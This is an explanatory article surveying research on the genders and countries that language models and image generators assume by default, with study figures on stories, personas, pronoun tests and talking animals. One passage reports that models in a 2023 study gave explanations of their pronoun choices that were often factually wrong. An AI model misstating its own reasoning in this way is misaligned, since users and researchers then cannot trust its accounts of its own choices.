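# Default assumptions about gender and culture in language models, and tools that flag them

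## What a default assumption is

A default assumption is a detail, such as a person's gender or country, that a language model adds when the prompt neither states nor implies it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a prompt is the text a user gives the model. Most research on default assumptions concerns gender, and researchers usually study it by asking a model for stories or short biographies of people in various jobs. Research on the countries and customs that models assume is mostly newer.

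The request "Write a 100-word story about a surgeon" specifies only a length and an occupation. A model might write about Dr. Elena Vasquez, who hopes she will be home for Thanksgiving as she operates in Boston on a patient who cannot afford the $40,000 bill. The model chose the pronoun, the name, the city, the currency and the holiday. Dollars and Thanksgiving follow reasonably from setting the story in Boston, so the real assumption behind those three details is the city. The surgeon's gender is a separate assumption, because neither the request nor the setting determines it.

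The answer is invented for illustration, but language models are known to use the name often. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Anthropic's Claude for biographies of fictional experts, with 30 prompts per version. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and in 6% of those from the later Sonnet 4.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" at a rate of up to 93%.

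Models rarely leave a character's name, location or gender out of a story. Of the 20,000 model-written stories behind *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), 19,864 contain a character's name and the same number contain a location. For *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (2024), Menz, Kuderer and colleagues requested 6,000 very short stories about doctors, surgeons and nurses, and only 91 had no usable "he" or "she" for the main character. Models also add defaults when they edit someone else's writing. In tests for *ProText* (2026), models that rewrote texts with no stated gender often added one, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor.

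### Underspecified prompts and locales

The surgeon request is an underspecified prompt, which means it leaves out a detail on which the answer depends. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an omission after which "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". The paper is about software, such as a travel assistant whose developer forgot to mention visas. Its results suggest that not every guess is a fault. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. But the guesses were unstable. For example, one update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that a reader could skim, when the prompt had not asked for that.

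People often leave details out of questions and are usually understood. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) start *Location Not Found* from this observation, which they credit to the philosopher Paul Grice, and give the example "When does the tax year end?" The question looks complete to someone in London or Sydney, but the answer is 5 April in London and 30 June in Sydney. The question lacks a locale, which is a country or region with its own laws, units, dates and customs. The language of the question narrows the choice of locale without settling it. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language in 29 countries, including Switzerland and Haiti.

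A model can make a wrong default assumption even if it answers correctly when the prompt supplies the missing detail. For example, it may give the right emergency number when a question names Indonesia, but answer 911 when the question is written in Indonesian and names no country. A quiz on national facts would miss this error because its questions name the country. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports the same gap for gender. When asked who typically does a given job in a given country, models gave answers that resembled those of people surveyed there, but they over-represented men when generating media in the local languages.

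Grammar can supply a gender too. The generic masculine is the use of masculine forms for people of unknown or mixed gender, as in "a surgeon must wash his hands", or in the Spanish *los cirujanos* for a group of male and female surgeons. In a hospital rule, "his" may therefore be only a grammatical convention, but in a story about one surgeon it identifies that surgeon as a man. This is one reason stories and biographies are convenient test material. In some languages, it is hard for a writer to stay neutral. For example, someone translating the English word "nurse" into Spanish has to choose between *enfermera* and *enfermero*.

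### A tendency over many outputs

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, the system picks one, and the model then calculates new probabilities with that word added to the text. If, after "The surgeon washed", "her" has a probability of 0.8 and "his" has 0.2, about one story in five will use "his". Because every later word depends on the earlier ones, that choice tends to settle the surgeon's gender for the rest of the story.

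A single "he" is not enough to show a model's default assumption, so Menz and colleagues repeated their test many times. They combined ten openings, such as "Write a 100-word story about a surgeon", with ten endings and sent each of the 100 resulting prompts to each model five times. They therefore requested 500 surgeon stories per model, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points. The surgeon was "she" in 80% of the stories from GPT-4, 64% from Gemini Pro, 59% from Llama 2 and 36% from GPT-3.5, so a user who tried the prompt once and got a man could have been using any of the four. The team ran these tests between December 2023 and January 2024, and all four models are now old, but the method is still useful.

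A default depends on the wording of the prompt as well as the model. When Menz and colleagues put "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic" before the occupation, the share of women among the doctors and surgeons fell below 12% in every model, though gender still wasn't mentioned in the prompt. "This model assumes surgeons are women" is therefore shorthand for a result from a particular set of prompts.

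Names show the same thing on a smaller scale. A blogger named Voss, in *AI Names*, asked Claude 100 times to name a spaceship pilot for a novel and got "Kira Voss" 31 times and "Kira Vance" 19 times. A single answer would not have revealed the pattern, and even the most common name appeared in fewer than a third of the answers. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measure this kind of repetition as the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a first name. With ordinary prompts, it averaged 7.3% across the 20 models they tested.

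The probabilities come from training, which developers carry out in stages. A base model has been trained only to predict text and has not yet learned to act as an assistant. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates, a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, so it might continue the surgeon request with more writing exercises, as if the request were one item in a list. The later stages, called post-training, turn a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, then on people's preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The chatbots that most people use have been through post-training, as had the four models that wrote the surgeon stories.

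### Assumption, description and treatment

People debating gender bias in language models often conflate three things: which group a model assumes, which the surgeon stories measure; how it describes that group; and how it treats a person whose group the prompt states. These need different tests, and a good result on one is little evidence of how a model will do on the others.

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, measured how language models describe women and men. They asked three models for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. They then sorted the results by pronoun and looked for words that set the women apart from the men. In GPT-4o mini's descriptions of engineers, "empowered" was one of the words that marked the women, while "startup" and "technical" marked the men. Across many occupations, words such as "empathy",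 "yoga" and "advocate" went with women. GPT-4o mini produced more women than the older GPT-3.5 did, but its descriptions of them were more gendered, with wording closer to what it used when the prompt asked for a woman.

*Bias Perpetuates Bias* examined six letters of recommendation that ChatGPT wrote for "a phenomenal surgeon", with "female" or "male" added to the description. The letters for women more often mentioned compassion and empathy, while those for men more often mentioned reputation and skill. Six letters are too few to be strong evidence, but the pattern is consistent with what Mickel and colleagues found in a far larger sample.

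Treatment concerns how a model handles people whose gender it has been given. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, researchers had models summarize pairs of care notes that differed only in the person's gender, then compared the summaries. Google's model Gemma listed a man's "delirium, chest infection, and Covid-19" but described the same conditions as "health complications" in the version about a woman. This is a difference in treatment rather than a default assumption, because the notes stated the gender.

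*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* tests both assumption and treatment. To test assumption, researchers had GPT-4 invent 1,000 patients with heart failure, and 901 were men, compared with about half in reality. To test treatment, they changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical cases and compared how the model ranked the possible diagnoses. A developer could make the model invent equal numbers of men and women without changing any difference in how it diagnoses them. This report is about assumption and discusses the other two only where they bear on it.

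### What to compare a default with

Whether 36% is too many women or too few depends on the reference distribution, the set of shares we compare a model's output with. Three reference distributions are common in work on gender and occupations.

An equal split expects half women and half men in every job. Labour statistics give the shares among people who actually do the job; for surgeons, Menz and colleagues used US Census data, in which 18% were women. Human stereotype ratings record what people believe about a job, whatever the statistics show. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used an older study whose participants rated occupations from 1 (no association with men) to 7 (a complete one), and converted each rating into a percentage:

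male association = (rating − 1) / 6 × 100%

A rating of 4 becomes 50%, and 6 becomes about 83%. Beliefs about occupations differ from the facts. Across the 106 occupations that Chen and colleagues compared, the median male share was 47.3% in the US labour statistics and 56.5% in the ratings.

In 500 stories by GPT-3.5, 36% of the surgeons were women, which is twice the Census figure but 14 points below an equal split. Whether the stories include too many women or too few therefore depends on the baseline.

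Each reference also has an assumption built into it. An equal split between women and men leaves out everyone else, and Mickel and colleagues, who looked for non-binary people in their personas, found none from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1. Labour statistics are specific to a country, so anyone who checks a story against US figures has chosen a locale that the prompt didn't specify. This may hardly matter for surgeons, since *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) cites 17% women for the United Kingdom, in line with the US figure, but figures for other countries may differ.

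To measure country defaults, Mor-Lan and colleagues count how often a model's reply contains the American answer, then subtract the share of cases in which that answer would also be correct locally. If a model answers 21 to a question in Indonesian about the legal drinking age, it could be defaulting to the American answer or giving the correct Indonesian one, because the two countries have the same limit.

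### History: from word embeddings to 2023

The surgeon was a test case for default assumptions about gender long before language models. In a riddle that first drew public attention about fifty years ago, a father dies in a car accident, and the surgeon due to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" One answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues (2022) put the riddle and variants of it to 6,987 people in seven studies. In the first study, more than 70% of participants did not think of the mother.

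Computer scientists took their early methods from the same branch of psychology. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, trace them to the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts such as a group and a quality. Its counterpart for machines, the Word Embedding Association Test, uses word embeddings instead of reaction times. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words from similar contexts close together, and the test checks whether the words for certain jobs lie nearer to "man" or to "woman". A version for whole sentences followed in 2019.

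Once models could complete text, researchers began studying their use of pronouns. According to a summary by Mickel and colleagues, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, linked more occupations to male pronouns than to female ones, and GPT-3 linked men to jobs that mostly men do and women to jobs that mostly women do. In 2023 Hadas Kotek and colleagues found much the same in four newer models, using sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could refer to either person. The models tended to choose the person who fitted the stereotype, and many of the explanations they gave were factually wrong.

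Most of these tests mentioned gender through a pronoun, a name or a list of options. In a forced-choice test, the model must pick one of the offered options, such as "he" or "she". In open-ended generation, the model writes freely, as in the surgeon stories, and researchers infer its assumptions from the text. A change in findings between 2020 and 2025 could therefore be partly due to a change in the type of test.

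A default assumption has more than one source. Chen and colleagues compared stories about the same occupations from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and from newer models. Men were the protagonists in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories. In English stories about workers, most models tested since then write more women than men. GPT-2 XL is a base model and the newer ones are assistants, so age is not the only difference between them.

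The older male default persists elsewhere. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) documents it in stories about animals. *Beyond the Prompt* found that five of six image generators drew men 92 to 100% of the time when prompted for surgeons.

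## Which gender models give to people in different jobs

Most chatbots that researchers have tested since 2024 write about more women than men in English stories and profiles of workers. The share of women still varies by job in a familiar pattern, high for nurses and childcare workers and low for electricians and truck drivers. Other kinds of test can give different results for the same model. GPT-4o, for instance, leans towards men when it fills in a missing pronoun and towards women when it writes a story.

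### Resolving an ambiguous pronoun

One test is to give a model a sentence with two workers and one pronoun, and ask which worker the pronoun refers to. WinoBias, a public collection of 3,160 such sentences, dates from 2018, and developers have probably trained models on it since. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) therefore wrote 15 new sentences for *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, each pairing a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one.

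Each sentence appeared in four versions. "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" was repeated with the jobs swapped, and then both sentences were repeated with "he". The four versions help separate a gender stereotype from other reasons for an answer. A model that always picked the subject of the sentence would answer "doctor" or "nurse" depending on the word order, whatever the pronoun. A model that picked the nurse because a junior person is more likely to be in trouble for lateness would answer "nurse" all four times. A model that followed a gender stereotype would answer "nurse" for both sentences with "she" and "doctor" for both with "he".

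All four of the 2023 models that Kotek and colleagues tested leaned towards gender stereotypes when a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. With "she", the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female job, and with "he", 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male one. They pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When names made it clear who the pronoun referred to, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", they were right in 97 to 99% of cases.

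The models' explanations did not reliably show how they assigned gender to jobs. For a sentence about a professor and a teaching assistant, one answer matched "he" to the professor and another matched "she" to the assistant. The explanation in both answers was that the chosen noun was the closest one to the pronoun.

Because the test supplies the pronoun, it can show which job a model links with "she", but not how often the model would write a doctor as a woman in open-ended writing.

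### Completing a sentence or listing names

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) compared four test formats using the same 45 occupations and four models. In the first, the model filled in a missing pronoun in a sentence such as "The cashier received compliments for ___ friendly demeanor". In the second, it saw the sentence once with "his" and once with "her" and picked the likelier version. In the third, it saw only the words before the pronoun and supplied the next one. Each of these three formats used 20 sentences per occupation and five repetitions, which gave 4,500 answers per model. In the fourth, the model listed ten first names for a person in the job, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

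For each model and format, a fitted straight line relates the share of women in the answers to the share in the US workforce. The table below shows the share of women each line predicts in the answers for a job that is half female in reality.

| Format | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing pronoun | 20% | 38% | 40% | 29% |
| Pick the likelier of two sentences | 77% | 85% | 76% | 70% |
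| Continue the sentence | 25% | 40% | 43% | 35% |
| List ten first names | 46% | 37% | 43% | 46% |

GPT-4o's share of women rises from 38% to 85% between the first two rows, while the four models differ by at most 20 points within any row. Döll and colleagues conclude that the format affects the result more than the choice of model. The lists of names come closest to an even split overall, which they attribute to the model writing ten names at a time. A list can include both men and women, which a single pronoun can't.

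Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 4 Sonnet. Their index averages seven tests into one score. Five test how models handle pronouns given in the prompt, such as whether a model keeps using "xe" for someone, or solves a maths problem equally well when the pronoun in it changes. The other two test default assumptions by having the model continue a sentence such as "My friend is a doctor" or "My friend likes running" and counting the pronouns it uses.

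The job sentences covered 40 strongly male-dominated and 40 strongly female-dominated occupations. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Llama 4 and two older open models, Vicuna and Zephyr, also used "she" far more than "he", while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral used the two more equally. "They" rarely passed 10% in any model. No model used newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ze" without a cue.

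A model can use "he" and "she" equally often overall and still follow the stereotype for every job. This would happen if it wrote "he" for all 40 male-dominated jobs and "she" for the other 40. The percentages above would not show this pattern, but the fairness score in the index would, because it is calculated for each prompt separately.

Several models still followed stereotypes when choosing "he" or "she" in the sentences about hobbies, colours and personality. GPT-4o strongly favoured "she" in traditionally feminine contexts, yet scored among the best models on the overall index. Shan and colleagues built the index to cover gender inclusivity broadly, so a high score is weak evidence about which gender a model assumes.

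### How researchers read gender from a story

Stories and biographies are closer to what people ask chatbots for, and the prompt doesn't have to mention gender. But researchers then have to work out the main character's gender from the text, usually with software because there are thousands of texts.

The simplest way to tell which gender a model has given someone is to count pronouns. Mickel and colleagues compared the numbers of female, male and neutral pronouns in each text, along with titles such as "Ms." and "Mr.", and discarded texts without a clear result. Their method was more than 99.6% accurate on a test set, but for some models it discarded up to a fifth of the texts.

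Counting pronouns works less well when a story has several characters, because many of them may refer to someone else. It fails when the character narrates. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found that 15.9% of a set of 9,600 stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. They instead used a language model to identify the character's gender. Their prompts for this set stated the gender, so they could check the model's answers, which were right for 90.5% of the stories, wrong for 5.5% and inconclusive for the rest.

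Names are the other main clue. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name in every story and used a software package that estimates a name's gender from how people use it. The package was 98.77% accurate on 3,000 stories they labelled by hand. They excluded only names that scored between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is neutral, so a name that leaned very slightly one way still counted fully as male or female.

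Döll and colleagues used a much stricter rule. They treated a name as unisex unless at least 95% of Americans with that name share a gender, and counted each unisex name as half male and half female. By that rule, 66% of the names GPT-4o gave to designers were unisex. The two rules could therefore produce quite different shares of women from the same list. The usual gender of a name can also vary by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's name in many other places. Models also sometimes give answers that aren't names, as when PaLM 2 offered "Baker" and "Saucier" as first names for cooks.

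A language model used as a judge also has to determine whether the text has a main character. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* used GPT-4o mini for this. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on an accuracy measure for texts with a single protagonist, but 0.75 when it first had to determine whether there was one.

### More women in the same order

Chen and colleagues asked ten models to begin a story about a main character in each of 106 occupations, and to give the setting and the character's full name. They repeated each request 75 times, in separate conversations so that no story could influence the next, for a total of 7,950 stories per model. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, four versions of Gemini (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Flash-8B, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2, and Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B.

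Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters, depending on the model. In 35 of the 106 occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women, while men reached that level in only 5. In jobs that are mixed or slightly male in reality, such as lawyer, the characters were often mostly women. The older GPT-2 XL had written mostly about men.

To measure the overall surplus, Chen and colleagues take the male share in a model's stories for each job, subtract the male share in a reference distribution, and average the differences over all N jobs:

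mean deviation = (1 / N) × Σ (model's male share − reference male share)

Every model produced a smaller share of men than US labour statistics show. The gap ranged from 14 percentage points for the smallest Gemma 2 to 29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, and was 19 for GPT-4o. Compared with human stereotype ratings, the gap was about five points larger for every model, because the ratings overstate the share of men on average.

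The mean deviation describes the level and ignores the order of the jobs. For the order, the team used Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It goes through every possible pair of jobs and checks whether both rankings put the same job first:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when knowing one ranking barely helps you predict the other. Comparing two rankings of 106 jobs means checking 5,565 pairs of jobs.

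A model can underrepresent men in every job and still rank the jobs correctly by their share of men. In a hypothetical example, men make up 10%, 50% and 90% of the workers in three jobs, but 2%, 15% and 70% of the characters who hold those jobs in a model's stories. The differences are −8, −35 and −20 points, so the mean deviation is −21. But the order of the jobs is the same in both sets of figures, so all three pairs agree and tau is 1.

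The ten models' rankings matched the human stereotype ratings fairly closely, with a tau between 0.46 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 0.74 (the smallest Gemma 2). Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.74 means 87% of pairs of jobs are in the same order in both rankings. Every model matched labour statistics less closely, with a tau between 0.34 and 0.66.

This suggests that the models reflect beliefs about jobs more than the facts, though the difference is sometimes small. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the statistics. Some of the gap may also come from how the US statistics group jobs. They put writers and authors in one category, for example, while the ratings separate them, and jobs that share a labour figure can't be ranked against each other.

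Kotek and colleagues found a similar difference in the 2023 models they tested, but mainly for "he". For "he", the correlation (tau) was 0.67 with human ratings and 0.50 with labour statistics. For "she", the correlations were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.46.

### Nearly one gender per job

Even the two measures together can miss a distortion. If the model in the invented example had given the three jobs 0%, 50% and 100% men, its mean deviation would have been zero and its tau 1, even though it left out all the men in the first job and all the women in the third.

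*Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.5 million profiles of people in 41 US occupations, generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Each profile had a field for gender, so the researchers did not have to infer it. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave everyone the same gender. GPT-4 did so for 99% of people and Gemini for 89%. A user who asks for one profile would never notice, but someone who fills a training course or a test database with them would get a workforce far more segregated by gender than the real one.

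In 137 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the majority gender in the model's output matched the majority in the real job. In 20 of the other 27, a mostly male job became mostly female. Women are 23% of American chefs but were the majority of chefs in all four models' output. Women were most overrepresented in professional jobs such as engineer, author and biologist. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, against 15% in reality, and 85% of software developers, against 20%. Women were even rarer among the models' truck drivers, construction workers and electricians than in the real workforce.

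Van der Linden and colleagues also separated each model's overall shift towards one gender from its exaggeration of existing differences between jobs. In a job with a typical share of women, about 36%, the fitted shift was 7 to 11 points towards women for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral. For Gemini it was 8 points towards men, despite the female engineers it produced. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral exaggerated the differences between jobs slightly, and Gemini hardly did.

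Gadhia and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's share of women was higher than in US labour statistics in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the surplus grew during post-training.

### Who appears and how the text describes them

Mickel and colleagues counted women and men in personas and biographies generated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, women outnumbered men, even in male-dominated jobs. The models did not also add men to female-dominated jobs, many of which became 90 to 100% female. GPT-4o mini produced some non-binary people, but none in 35 of the 63 occupations.

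The team then asked whether the women and men in these texts differed in anything besides their pronouns. For each job and prompt, they generated texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They looked for words that were more frequent in one group than chance would explain. They adjusted for how often each word occurs in ordinary English and in all the generated texts, so that common words such as "the" would not appear distinctive by accident.

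This gave two lists of words per job. The team made two more from prompts that did specify a woman or a man. In this second pair, the words for GPT-4o mini's female engineers included "awards", "Stanford" and "underserved", and those for its male engineers included "opensource", "tackling" and "venture".

Finally, they compared the lists using the distances between word embeddings. For each word that marked the unspecified women, they found the nearest word on the list for specified women and averaged these distances. They did the same with the list for specified men, and subtracted:

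score = distance to words for specified women − distance to words for specified men

A negative score means that the texts resemble those the model writes when someone asks for a woman. In every job and model that could be compared, texts about women scored lower than texts about men. The model's biographies of women engineers therefore differ from those of men in more than the pronouns. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, the resemblance doubled for software engineers, cooks and chefs.

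The team also grouped the distinctive words by meaning and looked at the 30 groups that appeared most widely and differed most by gender. Most marked women. One contained "woman" and "female" and had no equivalent for men, while a group with "sports" and "basketball" marked men. Linguists use the term markedness for labeling the exception but not the default. The models marked women as the exception even where women were the majority.

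The extent of the harm this does is harder to establish. Many of the words associated with women, such as "inspire" and "passion", are compliments, and Mickel and colleagues accept that any single use may not be a problem. They base their argument on the pattern across thousands of texts and on earlier social science about stereotypes, and did not test how readers respond.

### Why the formats disagree

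*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* tested five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1, on 12 occupations and 10 household tasks. When the models were asked who usually does each job or task, their answers were about 44% male, an approximate figure because it counts "most often men" as 75%. When they wrote scripts and other media about someone doing it, 66% of the protagonists were men. For cooking, the male share was 16% in the answers and 79% in the scripts and other media.

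That is a shift towards men, whereas the stories that Chen and colleagues collected had a large surplus of women. The researchers suggest that the results differ because their prompts named a nationality, many were in languages other than English, the roles were different, and they did not rely on names to identify gender. We can't tell from the study how much each difference contributed.

Forced-choice tests also mention gender explicitly, which Chen and colleagues argue may reveal the test's purpose and let a model adapt its answers. This could explain why all four models in the comparison by Döll and colleagues preferred "her" when given two complete sentences. But the same models leaned towards men when given a missing pronoun to fill in or a sentence to finish. Those prompts also listed male and female pronouns, so seeing both options can't be the whole explanation.

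How often a model uses each gender also depends on temperature, a setting developers use to control how much chance enters its choice of words. If a model gives "she" a probability of 55%, a little over half of its answers will use "she" at an ordinary temperature. With the temperature close to zero, as in the tests by Döll and colleagues, nearly all of them will. A slight preference then looks the same as a strong one, and Döll and colleagues recommend looking at the underlying probabilities instead.

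Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*, built a tool for a similar purpose. It generates hundreds of continuations of a prompt and draws them as a branching diagram, so the less likely ones are visible too. They also collect evidence that fixed sentence templates are unreliable, because a model may respond more to a sentence's grammatical structure than to its meaning.

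The choice of jobs can be enough to change which gender a model gives more often. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports that 172 of 360 GPT-3.5 stories about nine professions had a female protagonist, slightly fewer than had a male one. Mickel and colleagues found more women than men across 63 jobs with the same model. The prompts also differed, so it would be unwise to read much into either total.

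### Tests of newer models

*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* came out in November 2026 but tested GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, so a recent study may test old models. The newest models in the job tests above, GPT-5.1 and OLMo 3, are from late 2025.

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) collected 10,000 profiles from each of 12 models, including the GPT-5 family, older OpenAI models and three from Mistral. They used Cramér's V to measure how strongly attributes such as gender and occupation are associated. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. Across 16 combinations of attributes, newer and larger models were not consistently less biased, and some associations weakened in one release and returned in a later one.

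These results are hard to compare with those of the story tests. Cramér's V measures how much the gender split differs between jobs, not the overall share of women, so a model that made 80% of people women in every job would get the best possible score, 0. Models also had to write 20 "diverse" profiles at a time, which encourages them to vary the profiles.

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested more recent models on a task unrelated to jobs. They gave ten models short phrases in the style of a young child, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and asked for the writer's name, age and gender. They tested nine of the models in May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Fable 5 in June and July.

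Some models went against the stereotype more often for feminine phrases, and others did so more often for masculine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro went against it in about 31% of its answers to feminine phrases but 1% of those to masculine ones. It sometimes attributed a phrase about a doll to a boy, but almost never attributed one about a Superman figure to a girl. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 showed the same tendency. Mistral Small 4 showed the opposite, at 16% for feminine phrases and 39% for masculine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also went against the stereotype more often for masculine phrases, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Bolzoni and Capraro left out the control phrases that stated the writer's gender. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three others showed no significant difference. All ten models followed the stereotype in most of their answers to both kinds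 of phrase.

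## Where models still default to male

GPT-4o makes most of the workers in its English stories women, but only 2.8% of its talking animals are female. Image generators draw mostly men in jobs that women and men hold in about equal numbers, and translation systems use masculine forms for most workers whose gender the source text doesn't specify.

### Talking animals

For *Neutrality Bites*, Imani Finkley, Yuanxi Li and Melanie Walsh of the University of Washington gave six models the start of a story, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving", and had them complete it in up to three sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the setting (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature. They repeated each combination 50 times and collected 23,800 stories. They then used software to identify the pronouns that referred to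 the animal rather than to another character, such as a farmer.

The animal was male in 40.6% of the stories and female in 2.2%. In the rest, the models used "it" or repeated the animal's name, as in "the pig". Of the stories that gave the animal a gender, about 95% made it male.

| Writer | Female | Male | Neutral or ungendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (river setting only) | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
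| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

The newer GPT-5.1 wrote far more male animals than GPT-4o. Models with a low share of male characters did not necessarily write more female ones. Mistral's model wrote only nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model to write at least one female character for each of the seven animals.

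The choice of animal affected a character's gender much more than the setting or the temperature did. Across all six models, 8 of 3,400 bears and 19 of 3,400 dogs were female. Just over half of all the female characters were cats, but most cats were neutral or ungendered, as were 96% of birds.

The figures for people come from an earlier survey by Walsh and the data-journalism outlet *The Pudding*, in which 1,327 readers completed almost the same line. Their share of male animals was close to the models' average, but their share of female animals was much higher. The paper reports a sixfold difference, but it compares the models' stories from all four settings with a survey that used only the river. In the river stories alone, the models made 31.6% of the animals male and 2.8% female, and people's share of female animals was nearly five times the models'. Among the river animals that had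 a gender, 92% of the models' were male, compared with 75% of the people's. The readers volunteered through social media and email, so they may not be typical of English speakers.

The researchers suspect that developers have trained models to avoid gender as a precaution against bias. In a statement from the University of Washington (2026), Walsh called this a hypothesis, because most of the models are proprietary and "we can only poke at them from the outside". The hypothesis is open to doubt because people also left the animal's gender open in almost half of their stories, and English writers can call an animal "it" but would not use the word for a person. The team did not try the same line with human characters, which would have helped to show whether the models avoid gender because of their training or because the character is an animal.

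### Pictures of people at work

Gender is harder to leave out of a picture of a person than out of a story about an animal. For *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), Contreras sent 75 prompts to 13 commercial image generators in July and August 2025. Each prompt described someone at work in gender-neutral terms such as "a person". A third of the jobs were stereotypically male, a third were stereotypically female, and a third had no strong stereotype. The generators refused ten requests and produced 965 images.

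| Type of job | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce | Men in the global workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

The images showed a higher share of men than the US workforce in stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs and jobs without a strong stereotype. The difference was slight in the stereotypically female jobs and largest, at 18 percentage points, in the jobs without a strong stereotype. Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes, which is true of the stereotypically male jobs, but a general shift towards men fits all three groups better.

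The share of men across all 75 jobs ranged from 47% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73% for Recraft V3, with Google's Imagen 4 at 52%. Each generator made only one image per prompt, so these figures have a margin of error of about 11 points. That is small enough to tell the top of the range from the bottom, but too large to rank generators with similar shares in the middle.

Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing software. The software used a language model to judge whether each image showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 images. The workforce figures are less certain, because Contreras had four language models look them up and took the median of their answers.

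The language of the prompt can also affect who appears in an image. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 for pictures of people in science and technology jobs. They wrote the prompts in English, in German with the generic masculine, and in German with a pair form that names both a woman and a man. The generators drew too many men in all three cases, but the pair form reduced the surplus.

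### Languages that mark gender

The English sentence "The vet is tired" doesn't specify the vet's gender. In German, the usual choices are *Der Tierarzt ist müde* for a man and *Die Tierärztin ist müde* for a woman, with different articles and nouns. German has grammatical gender, which means that every noun belongs to a class, such as masculine or feminine, and words like articles have to match it. The class is arbitrary for objects (the German word for "table" is masculine), but for people it usually follows the person's gender.

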